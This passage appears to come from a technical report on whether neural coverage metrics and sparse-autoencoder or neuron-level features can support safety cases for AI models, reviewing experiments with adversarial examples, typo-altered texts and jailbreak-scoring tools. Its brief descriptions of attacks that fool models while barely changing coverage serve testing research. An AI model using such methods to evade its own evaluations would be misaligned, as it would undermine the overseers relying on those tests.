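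A transformer also produces a separate activation for every token (a word or part of a word), and Ren and colleagues averaged these over the whole input. The average is stable and takes little compute, but it can hide a strong activation on a single token. If a neuron outputs 10 on one token and 0 on the other 127, its average is 0.08, too low to count as active at any threshold they used.

With 5,000 inputs from classification tasks, the neuron coverage of Meta's Llama-2 was 96.6 per cent at a threshold of 0.25, 60.3 per cent at 0.5 and 37.1 per cent at 0.75. Any of these figures would mean very little in a safety case without its threshold. Causal coverage of the same model, measured on three layers to limit computation, was 1.7 per cent. Sign-sign coverage required too much computation to include, because it compares every test with every other.

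### Neural Coverage and its eight requirements

Yuan and colleagues wanted a metric without thresholds or buckets. They argue that a layer, and not a neuron, is the smallest meaningful unit of a network, because the neurons in a layer process features of the input jointly. From this and some practical concerns they derive eight requirements. A coverage metric should:

1. describe a neuron's continuous output precisely, instead of reducing it to "on" or "off";
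2. take account of how neurons vary together;
3. analyse how the outputs of a layer are distributed;
4. respond to density, since unusual behaviour may lie in thinly populated regions inside the normal range;
5. be able to use what the training data reveal about the network;
6. consist of matrix operations, which graphics processors do quickly;
7. be cheap to update when a new test arrives;
8. have no settings for the user to choose.

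The sixth came from experience with testing guided by the existing metrics, where calculating coverage took most of the time. Rewriting the calculations as matrix operations made them over 100 times faster. The eighth addresses the sensitivity to thresholds and section counts.

Their own metric, Neural Coverage or NLC, starts from the variance of each neuron's output, which measures how widely the output spreads around its mean. It adds the covariance of each pair of neurons, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. For a layer *l* with *m* neurons,

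NLC*ₗ* = (1/*m*²) × Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* |cov(*nᵢ*, *nⱼ*)|,

where the covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. The score for the network is the sum over its layers.

In the four-neuron example, the first layer has variances of 0.0067 and 0.0156 and a covariance of −0.0067. The covariance's absolute value counts twice, once for each order of the pair, so the layer scores 0.0356/4 = 0.0089. The second layer scores 0.0517, giving a total of 0.0606, which has no obvious meaning by itself. Yuan and colleagues intend the metric for comparing test suites and for guiding a program that generates new tests, and they report that it did both better than earlier metrics. Qualifying as a coverage criterion does not establish that any of these metrics predicts failures.

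### When more testing lowers the score

NLC is the variance-based metric from the earlier example, where adding tests at +5 and −5 to tests at +10 and −10 lowered the score from 100 to 62.5. Kim and colleagues argue that NLC does not qualify as a coverage metric. Two of the five, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had proposed a rival metric, surprise coverage, but anyone can check the main objections with simple arithmetic.

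This is not a rare accident. If *n* tests have a standard deviation of σ, a further test lowers the variance whenever its distance from the mean is less than

σ × √((*n* + 1)/*n*).

Ren and colleagues give a similar condition, but with the fraction inverted. In a large suite, the threshold is about one standard deviation from the mean. If the outputs follow a bell curve, roughly two-thirds of new tests of the same kind lower that neuron's variance. In a small suite, even a test that produces a new extreme can lower it. For example, after outputs of +10 and −10, an output of +12 is the most extreme so far, yet it reduces the variance from 100 to 98.7.

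The effect also appears in language models. Ren and colleagues doubled the size of their test suites by adding inputs that an attack had altered until the model misclassified them. Average NLC fell in all nine combinations of three models and three attacks. For Llama-2, it fell from 0.180 to between 0.162 and 0.177, depending on the attack.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy counts a test only when it raises the score, so the result depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues ran the same test images through three networks in 20 random orders and compared the highest and lowest scores. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the lowest score was between 0.84 and 4.22 per cent below the highest. For ImageNet, the gap was between 7.46 and 10.42 per cent. Without shuffling, the scores were identical. A developer could fix the order in advance, but the score would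 then partly reflect an arbitrary choice.

Yuan and colleagues also decline to set a maximum for NLC and advise developers to raise the score as far as they can. They reasonably point out that a percentage metric can reach its maximum too early. CIFAR-10's training images alone give one network 100 per cent neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.2, after which the metric cannot guide further testing. They suggest that when the score stops rising, it is a sign that the tests have explored nearly all of the network's behaviour. But the score also stops rising when a test generator keeps producing the same kind of input. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC may still be useful for guiding a generator, but not as a stopping rule.

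They also object that adding up absolute covariances discards the structure that NLC was meant to capture. Suppose three neurons each have a variance of 4. In one case, the first and second have a covariance of 1, as do the second and third, while the first and third have none. In the other, only the first and third vary together, with a covariance of 2. The entries of both covariance matrices sum to 16, so the scores are equal.

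The sum can be higher for the weaker of two suites. For two neurons that can each be 0 or 1, a suite with only the combinations (0, 0) and (1, 1) scores 0.25. Adding the two missing combinations, (0, 1) and (1, 0), removes the covariance and halves the score to 0.125.

Kim and colleagues propose replacing the sum with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the activations spread over. The determinant does separate the two cases with three neurons, with values of 56 and 48. In the example with two neurons, it is zero for the suite with two combinations and positive for the suite with all four. But they concede that it shares NLC's fundamental problems. It also stays at zero until there are more tests than neurons in the layer, and a single neuron whose output never changes keeps it at zero however many tests are added.

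Adding up the layers' scores also lets the last layer dominate the total. It contributed over 89 per cent in all the networks that Kim and colleagues examined, and 90.85 per cent in one with 54 layers. This may be because some layers produce larger numbers, since multiplying a layer's outputs by ten multiplies its score by 100. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting each layer separately, as programmers do with files. But if each of two test suites covers a different layer better, there may then be no clear way to rank them.

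Kim and colleagues also dispute how Yuan and colleagues evaluated NLC. Because there is no true coverage value to compare against, Yuan and colleagues ranked test suites in an order they considered obvious and checked which metrics agreed. They assumed, for example, that ordinary test images should score higher than images altered by an attack that failed to change the network's answers. Kim and colleagues made 101 faulty versions of a network and found that the ordinary images exposed 44 of them and the altered images 46. This result casts doubt on the assumed ranking, although a difference of two is too small to show that the altered images are better.

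### A neuron without a requirement

Even with a metric that avoids all these flaws, a developer who finds an uncovered neuron cannot trace it to a requirement, as an aircraft engineer would with an uncovered line of code. The developer can search for an input that activates the neuron, and DeepXplore automates this search by adjusting an image step by step to raise the neuron's output. But the developer cannot work out from the neuron what the network should answer for that input.

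Pei and colleagues found some neurons in the fully connected layers of their image networks very hard to activate, so they excluded those layers when they measured how long it took to reach 100 per cent neuron coverage. A developer cannot easily tell whether such a neuron serves no purpose or responds to a rare situation that the tests have missed, so it may be unclear whether the neuron needs covering.

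The other metrics also don't measure whether the network's answers are correct. In the four-neuron example, test 3 drove C to 1.2, above any value it reached in training. Boundary coverage counts this as an item covered, whether the network's answer was right or wrong. Surprise coverage likewise counts a bucket as filled whether the network handles the surprising input well or badly.

DeepXplore therefore needed a separate test oracle. Pei and colleagues ran three networks trained for the same task on each input and treated disagreement as a sign of error. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left on a picture of a road, but steered right, into the guard rail, when the picture was slightly darker. Comparing networks requires no human labels, but it misses mistakes that all the networks share, which is a real danger if they learned from the same data. It also suits tasks with one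 right answer better than open-ended requests, because two language models can give different but acceptable answers to a medical question, or give the same bad advice.

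## What experiments found about neural coverage metrics

Developers can use a neural coverage score in three ways: to search for failures by generating inputs that raise the score, to compare test suites, or to present a high score, together with tests that found no failures, as evidence that none remain. A safety case most needs the third use, but most experiments have studied the first two, and most have tested image classifiers.

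### Early doubts about image classifiers

Papers that proposed coverage metrics for neural networks usually cited the failures their tests found as evidence that the metrics worked. For example, *Testing Deep Neural Networks* reports that tests guided by sign-sign coverage and related criteria found undesired behaviour. It counts adversarial examples as bugs. These are inputs changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network get them wrong.

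In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) instead attributed such results to the search for adversarial examples rather than to coverage. A fine-grained coverage criterion divides a network's possible behaviour into many small regions. In a preliminary study, they found adversarial examples throughout this space, while natural images were very sparse in it. A tool that searches for adversarial examples will therefore find them almost anywhere.

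Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, objected that plain neuron coverage is too easy to satisfy, citing experiments in which 25 random inputs brought it close to 100 per cent. Pei and colleagues had found it much harder to satisfy, but they used a high threshold. Sekhon and Fleming also observed that a network can still misbehave on unusual inputs after coverage is complete. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reported the finding stated in their paper's title, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, where robustness means how well a network withstands adversarial examples.

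### Raising coverage on purpose

If coverage helps to find failures, an attack that also raises coverage should find more of them. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), using six image classifiers and two networks that steer a car. They modified two standard methods of making adversarial examples to also even out the activations within a layer, so that more neurons would cross the threshold. This gave them 2,095 test suites of 100 images each.

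They then measured how a suite's neuron coverage correlated with the share of its images that fooled the network. A correlation of 1 means the two always rise together, and −1 means one always falls as the other rises. Of the 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold, only two showed a strong positive correlation (0.7 or more), and 33 showed a negative one. The results were also erratic. Under one attack, at a threshold of 0.2, the correlation was 0.76 for a ten-layer digit classifier and −0.23 for a five-layer classifier of the same type.

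Higher coverage tended to make the images look less natural, according to two standard measures of image realism. The correlation between coverage and realism was negative in 44 of 64 results. Raising coverage could also skew the network's predictions towards certain classes, because some classes activate more neurons than others, so raising coverage pushes images towards those classes. Suites with higher coverage had less evenly spread predictions in 21 of 64 results, and a strong link in the other direction appeared in only three.

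The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65 per cent with no weight on the second goal, coverage, to 35 per cent with the greatest weight. This is partly to be expected, since a search with two goals usually does worse at each. The experiment therefore shows that a tool finds fewer failures when it also tries to raise coverage, but not that a suite with high coverage is worse for any reason beyond this trade-off. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective, but they don't call it useless.

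Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, used coverage both to defend networks and to attack them. They used their own measure of coverage, based on how evenly each neuron's activations spread over its range. An ordinarily trained network correctly classified 82 per cent of unaltered images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Its accuracy fell to 13 per cent under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that uses the network's weights to work out which pixels to change. Training that also rewarded coverage raised accuracy under attack to 28 per cent, but training on PGD's adversarial examples raised it to 71 per cent. When they added coverage to the attack, it reduced the ordinary network's accuracy only to 79 per cent. These runs weighted coverage heavily, but they report that no weight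 made coverage combined with adversarial training better than adversarial training alone.

### Suites of equal size

In early evaluations of coverage metrics, researchers often added adversarial images to an equal number of natural ones and saw coverage rise. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* that adding any images might have had the same effect. In a trial run, 5,000 natural images gave a *k*-multisection coverage of 58.5 per cent. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8 per cent, while adding 5,000 more natural images instead raised it to 64.5 per cent.

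Their main study covered seven metrics and nine combinations of network and data, including ImageNet classifiers, driving networks and a speech recogniser. For each combination and each kind of attack, they built 500 suites of the same size, with natural and adversarial inputs mixed in random proportions. A useful metric should give higher scores to the suites with more adversarial inputs. These are some of the correlations for suites of 1,000 inputs:

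| Network and type of alteration | *k*-multisection | Strong activation | Surprise (density version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, one-step attack | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Photographs in 100 classes, small optimised changes | −0.24 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50), repeated small changes | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Driving (Dave), altered lighting | −0.43 | −0.65 | 0.96 |
| Driving (Chauffeur), parts of the view blocked | −0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
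| Speech, altered audio | −0.51 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

In the fifth row, *k*-multisection coverage and surprise coverage rank the same 500 suites in almost exactly opposite orders. Two developers who chose different metrics would therefore disagree about which suite was better.

Across 29 combinations of network and attack, *k*-multisection coverage had a moderate or strong positive correlation in only one and a significant negative correlation in 13. Strong-activation coverage did best among the metrics based on individual neurons, with at least a moderate positive correlation in five combinations. The density version of surprise coverage was more promising, with at least a moderate positive correlation for five of the nine networks. But nobody has a rule for setting its upper limit on surprise. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to exclude the most surprising tenth of the inputs, the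 correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.08 for the digit classifier in the table and from 0.71 to −0.86 for one classifier of small photographs.

Chen and colleagues also built suites from natural inputs only, which are closest to what a developer would collect from ordinary use. They tested whether coverage correlated with the share of inputs that the network got wrong. None of the 61 combinations of metric and network showed even a moderate positive correlation, and 45 of the correlations were not statistically significant. They attribute this to the small number of errors on natural inputs, but the two ImageNet networks got about a third of their images wrong, so that cannot be the whole explanation. A more likely reason is that random suites of 1,000 images from one collection have similar error rates, typically within about 1.5 percentage points of the average, which leaves little variation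 for any metric to correlate with.

### Failures that add no coverage

In conventional software, developers write tests to raise coverage and fix the bugs these tests expose, which improves the program. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, looked for the same effect in eight image classifiers trained on digits, small photographs or house numbers. In each of ten rounds, they generated adversarial examples, added the 250 that raised coverage most to the training data, and retrained the network. Coverage grew, but none of their 11 measures of quality improved steadily. Across all the networks, every correlation between a coverage metric and a quality measure was between −0.4 and 0.4.

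They also compared PGD, which ignores coverage, with DeepHunter, a tool that blurs, rotates or otherwise alters images and uses coverage to decide which ones to alter further. PGD fooled seven of the eight networks more often than DeepHunter did, with success rates of nearly 100 per cent, and it changed the images far less. DeepHunter's success rates ranged from 62 to 94 per cent.

In another experiment, more relevant to a safety case, Yan and colleagues modified the gradient-based attack to limit the change in coverage while it searched for adversarial examples. The attack still succeeded almost every time on every network, and the failures it found would barely change the reported coverage.

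Coverage-guided tools can still find failures that other methods miss. Yan and colleagues found that networks retrained on images from PGD gained little or no protection against those from DeepHunter, and that retraining on images from coverage-guided tools left accuracy under PGD close to zero. They suspected that this was because the tools alter images differently, since PGD cannot rotate or blur them. Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated the work with nine networks in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), and restricted DeepHunter to the kind of pixel changes that PGD makes. Retraining with PGD still did not repair the failures that DeepHunter found.

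This is a good reason to use more than one testing tool, but DeepHunter's images may be useful for reasons other than coverage. Yang and colleagues sorted the images into those that had raised coverage and those that had not, and retrained networks on each group. The two sets of networks did not differ significantly in quality.

### Language models

Ren and colleagues studied these questions in transformer language models in 2026. Their models dated from 2018 to 2023 and ranged from ALBERT, with 12 million parameters, to a Llama model with 7 billion. They trained the models further for four classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing, and for translation and summarisation.

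To separate the effect of errors from the effect of extra inputs, they started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They made 5,000 altered versions that the model still got right and 5,000 that it got wrong. The alterations were of a similar kind. In one example, the model still answered correctly when "How" became "Htow", but not when "medicine" became "medicwne". They then added each altered set to the originals and measured the increase in coverage. For models of the Llama and GPT type, the increases in percentage points were:

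| Metric | Altered inputs, still correct | Altered inputs, now wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, *t* = 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| *k*-multisection, *k* = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong activation | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causal | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Averaged over all metrics and types of model, the erroneous inputs added only 0.32 percentage points more coverage than the harmless ones, according to the paper's headline figure. Its results section also gives 0.28, and the rounded changes in its table average 0.23. All five differences shown here are statistically significant, but most are too small to be useful. A developer could raise boundary coverage by more than 20 points by adding typing errors that the model handles correctly.

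Coverage was much better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared three test suites: 5,000 different texts, a suite of the same size made up of a few texts and many slightly altered copies of them, and a larger suite with even more copies. They expected coverage to be highest for the different texts and lowest for the smaller suite of copies, with the larger one in between. On the classification tasks, this order held in 26 of 33 combinations of metric, setting and model.

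Most of the exceptions concern the order of the two repetitive suites. In the published scores, the varied suite had higher coverage than the repetitive suite of the same size in 30 of 33 cases and tied with it in the other three, where neuron coverage was already close to 100 per cent. Llama-2's boundary coverage, for example, was 45.0 per cent on the varied suite and 26.3 per cent on the repetitive one. On translation and summarisation, the full expected order held in 18 of 22 cases.

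Coverage also depended on the number of categories in a suite. Ren and colleagues compared 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 texts from that category, and 5,000 texts split equally between two categories. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. For Llama-2, doubling the texts within one category raised boundary coverage from 31.3 to 32.7 per cent, while splitting the 5,000 texts between two categories raised it to 45.0 per cent.

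Their last experiment used coverage to guide a search for failures. A program replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses or repeated words until it had produced 10,000 new texts from 1,000 originals. In the guided versions, the program kept any text that raised coverage and altered it again.

| What guided the search | Texts that the model got wrong |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random changes) | 15.89% |
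| Neuron coverage | 16.04% |
| Strong-activation coverage | 18.01% |
| Boundary coverage | 18.15% |
| All three | 20.45% |

The gain from neuron coverage alone is 15 texts in 10,000, which could easily be chance. The gain from all three metrics is 4.56 percentage points, which is too large to be chance, but coverage may not account for all of it. As Ren and colleagues describe the procedure, the random version alters only the original texts, while the guided versions alter some texts several times. A text altered more times is more likely to confuse a model, or to change in meaning so that the original answer no longer applies. A fairer baseline would choose altered texts at random and alter them again.

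Ren and colleagues say the combination works better because the three metrics capture complementary aspects of the model's behaviour. This can hardly be true of boundary and strong-activation coverage. By the standard definitions, any text that drives a neuron above its training range for the first time raises both, so adding strong-activation coverage to boundary coverage should not change which texts the program keeps. Yan and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.94 between these two metrics in image classifiers.

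The results were similar for models of 110 million and 7 billion parameters, which gives some reason to expect the same from somewhat larger ones. But even the largest is small and old compared with the general-purpose models released in 2026, and the tasks were narrow. The study did not test long conversations, tool use or prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Computing time is another obstacle. Guiding the search with three of the fastest metrics took about four and a half minutes on the classification tasks but over two hours on translation and summarisation.

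### What variety is worth in a safety case

Defenders of coverage can accept most of the negative results and still argue that a score is meant to measure how varied the tests are, not to count errors, and that varied tests are worth having. Ren and colleagues' results support this argument and suggest, for example, that a developer who can afford to have people label only part of a large collection of texts could use coverage to choose a balanced selection.

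In a safety case, this supports a modest claim about the test suite. For example, a developer might have a language model generate 5,000 test prompts, and a reviewer might suspect that most of them are paraphrases of a few dozen. This suspicion is a defeater, because a clean result on near-copies is hardly better evidence than a clean result on the few dozen originals. The developer could help to answer it by showing that the suite's coverage score is well above that of a deliberately repetitive suite of the same size, measured on the same model with the same settings. Without that comparison, a score such as 45 per cent boundary coverage does not show whether the suite is varied.

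The developer may also have simpler ways to answer the reviewer. In the experiment with categories, the texts already had labels, so anyone could have counted the categories. Without labels, a developer could group the prompts by meaning, which requires no access to the model's neurons. Ren and colleagues did not compare coverage with either method, so it is unclear what the extra computation adds. A suite can also vary widely in topic and style and still be incomplete, for example because it contains no request for help with a weapon.

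Coverage guidance may make a model safer if it helps the developer find and fix more failures before release. But the evidence for that would be the failures found and the tests of the fixes, which the safety case could present without mentioning coverage.

### Full coverage and no failures

None of these studies tested certification directly, by checking whether networks that pass every test in a high-coverage suite later fail less often than networks that pass every test in a low-coverage one. Their correlations mostly concern how many failures a suite reveals, and even a perfect correlation would not establish how many failures remain when a network passes every test.

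Ren and colleagues' data do, however, include a suite with full coverage and no failures. Their 5,000 original texts were all ones that the model had classified correctly. For BERT, a Google model from 2018, these texts gave 100.0 per cent neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25, averaged over the classification tasks, and 99.6 per cent *k*-multisection coverage with ten sections. A developer with only this suite could have reported complete coverage and a perfect score. Yet small changes to the same texts produced just as many inputs that the model got wrong. (The comparison is slightly unfair, because the researchers had removed the texts that the model failed on, and an honest developer would have seen those failures.)

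Together with the attacks that barely changed coverage, this is strong evidence against the uniformity premise for neuron-based items. The model passed a test for nearly every item but failed on other inputs belonging to the same items. A developer therefore cannot use neuron coverage to support a claim that a model will not fail.

These results do not disprove a claim that the model rarely fails, because an attacker has to search for adversarial examples and ordinary users may seldom send anything like them. But neuron coverage does not support that claim either. It counts a neuron once, whether one request in a million activates it or half of them do, so it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

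## Interpretable internal features as things to cover

If developers knew what each part of a network represented, internal coverage could work much as code coverage does in aviation. Suppose one part becomes active whenever a model reads code with a security flaw, and no test has activated it. The developer can investigate this gap as an engineer would investigate an uncovered line of aircraft code. The tests may have missed a requirement, such as warning users about flaws in their code, or the requirements may not mention such flaws at all. The developer can then add the missing test or requirement. Learning that an unlabelled neuron stayed below 0.5 during testing gives the developer much less guidance about what to add.

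### Rewriting activations as features

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, long doubted that single neurons could be these parts, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, or pattern of activity across many neurons.

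A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to recover those directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time a current model from the AI company Anthropic. The autoencoder first converts the activations *x* at one layer into a much longer list of numbers, the features:

*fᵢ*(*x*) = max(0, *wᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*).

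It then rebuilds *x* as well as it can by adding up the features' directions *dᵢ*, each multiplied by how active its feature is:

*x̂* = *b* + Σ *fᵢ*(*x*) *dᵢ*.

Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*(*x*) ‖*dᵢ*‖.

The first term measures the error in the copy. The second penalises active features, which keeps most of them at zero, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

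Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with activations 3 and 4, and the autoencoder's dictionary (its full set of features) has three directions, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Both 3A + 4B and 5C reconstruct the activations exactly. The penalty is 7λ for 3A + 4B and 5λ for 5C, so training favours 5C, which uses only one feature.

The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in pictures as well as text. Others responded to deception, sycophancy or backdoors in code. Turning a feature up changed the model's output in ways that fitted the feature's apparent meaning, which is good evidence that the model uses these features.

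### A feature-coverage score

The simplest score is neuron coverage with the dictionary's features in place of neurons.

In the largest dictionary, 65 per cent of the features were "dead", staying at zero over a sample of ten million tokens. Dead features are a by-product of training the autoencoder, so a sensible coverage score excludes them, leaving about 12 million. The rarest concepts with their own feature occur roughly once in 12 million tokens, so a suite of 5,000 ordinary 200-token prompts has only about an 8 per cent chance of including any particular one. Developers would have to write tests specifically for rare features, which the features' labels make possible.

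The threshold matters here too. Strong activity in the bridge feature almost always means the text is about the bridge, but other San Francisco landmarks activate it weakly. With a low threshold, a question about another landmark would count as a test of the bridge.

An active feature may also have little effect on the model's answer. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and switched off active features one at a time to see which ones affected the answer, Sacramento. The five most influential features represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active, and just three of the ten most active features were among the ten most influential, though Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. A stricter criterion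 could count a feature only if switching it off changes the answer, much as MC/DC requires each condition to affect the outcome. This would take an extra run of the model for each active feature at each token, although an approximation that needs less compute identified eight of the ten most influential features.

Researchers have begun to build tools on these ideas. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) uses a dictionary to find concepts that are missing or rare in benchmarks and concepts on which models perform badly. A language model labels each concept by reading texts that activate it strongly, so an evaluator gets a readable list of gaps. *Less is Enough* (2026) finds the task-relevant features missing from a data set and generates new examples for them. It argues that grouping texts by similarity is a worse guide, because one cluster can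 merge several features and a single example then seems to cover them all. The paper proves that feature coverage is "exact by construction", meaning that it counts the dictionary's features without approximation, but the dictionary may be wrong.

*RACC* is closer to what a safety evaluator needs. It extracts safety concepts from a model's internal representations and scores tests on single concepts and on combinations of them. It is designed so that jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) raise the score and harmless prompts do not. This is sensible for comparing collections of attacks, but it leaves out failures that begin with a harmless request.

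All of these tools can help developers improve a test suite, but that is not evidence that a model which passes the suite will rarely fail.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, and tens of individual streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues looked for a feature for each borough by prompting the model with its name, taking the five most active features, and having a person judge whether any of their labels referred specifically to that borough. Even the largest dictionary of features had one for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. A test suite that activated every feature in the dictionary could therefore have missed the other 40 per cent without the coverage report showing the gap.

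The concepts missing from a dictionary tend to be rare. Common chemical elements almost always had a feature and obscure ones did not, and larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. This is a problem for safety testing, because detailed knowledge of how to make a particular pathogen is likely to be rare in the training data. Templeton and colleagues also thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and that doing so with existing methods would take more computing power than training the model had.

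A concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. The missing feature is therefore less of a problem for someone who wants to understand the model, but a developer who relies on such combinations to argue coverage has to test them as well as single features.

The dictionary also misses part of the activations. The three autoencoders left up to 35 per cent of the variance unexplained, and each covered only a single layer in the middle of the model. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a practical check: run the model on the rebuilt activations and measure how much worse it predicts text. A small average worsening is reassuring about ordinary text, but it could hide a large effect on a few dangerous requests. The survey also notes that there are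 no true labels to judge an autoencoder against.

The list of features also depends on the dictionary used. In the two-neuron example, a dictionary with only A and B would describe the same activations as 3A + 4B, so that one test would cover 100 per cent of the features. If the dictionary also includes C, the test covers only C, or 33 per cent of the features. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes a related criticism, that the original study measured how often a feature is relevant when it is active, but not how often the autoencoder finds a feature that is important. A safety case needs the second figure for its completeness premise.

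Some researchers study circuits instead, meaning small parts of the network that together carry out one behaviour. A circuit is closer to a function in a program, so it might be easier to tie to a requirement. But *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that listing all possible circuits in a complex model is computationally intractable, so nobody can calculate what share the tests have covered. The circuits researchers find can also be unstable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier work in which one common method found markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrased the prompts that define the behaviour.

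Two leading teams no longer have a complete list of a model's features as their main goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has made a similar change over the past year and now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within 18 months, such as monitoring for misbehaviour that a model does not put into words. A developer should probably not plan a safety case that depends on a complete list of features.

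### Neurons as units after all

In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. If they are right, much of the completeness problem changes, because a network's neurons are a fixed, finite list. Auditors would not have to choose a dictionary size or rely on an imperfect reconstruction of the network's activations, and two auditors would start from the same list.

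In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the standard examples of superposition. Cammarata ran preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Apparent mixtures often turned out to be extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations count.

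A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined another Qwen model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used these to predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. It is harder to tell a passage about Colorado from one about Utah. The descriptions could also be used to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. This result is more useful for coverage, because a developer could use the same method to produce a test for an untested neuron.

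In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. In *Part 2*, they compared finetuned models with the originals neuron by neuron, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that code coverage could not have revealed.

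These findings have limits that matter for a safety case. In a network with a million neurons, 2 to 4 per cent of the poles would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles that nobody understands. The list also covers only neurons in the feed-forward layers, so it omits the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects superposition in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on that stream, so both sides could be right about the part they studied.

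Larger models may also use more neurons at a time. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models grew, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This suggests that explaining any single answer would still take a lot of work even if we knew every neuron's job, though it does not test Cammarata's claim about how many jobs a neuron has.

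In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another pseudonymous writer, testingthewaters (2026), asks which texts the Goodfire researchers used and suggests repeating the work on gibberish, jailbreaks and other unusual inputs. The request is reasonable because if a description of a neuron holds for ordinary text but not for an attack, tests based on that description could miss what the attack does.

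### Does one test of a feature represent the rest?

Even if the list were complete and every label correct, the uniformity premise could still fail. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the same feature can respond both to code with security flaws and to abstract discussion of security flaws. A request for an essay about security flaws would cover the feature without testing whether the model writes unsafe code. Templeton and colleagues likewise warn that knowing about lies is different from lying.

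Neurons raise the same difficulty. Shone and Dunlap found one in a Llama model that adds the name "John" to the output, both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron's effect is clear, but activating it with a Bible question provides little evidence about how the model handles requests to crack passwords.

Behaviour also depends on which features are active together. When Templeton and colleagues asked about the biggest rival of Kobe Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features again mattered most, but the California feature now had little effect. Testing combinations quickly becomes impractical, as with *t*-way coverage. Twelve million live features form 7.2 × 10¹³ pairs. A token with 300 active features covers 44,850 pairs, so covering them all would take at least 1.6 billion tokens. Covering every group of three would take at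 least 65 trillion tokens. Most combinations probably never affect behaviour, but nobody knows which ones are safe to skip.

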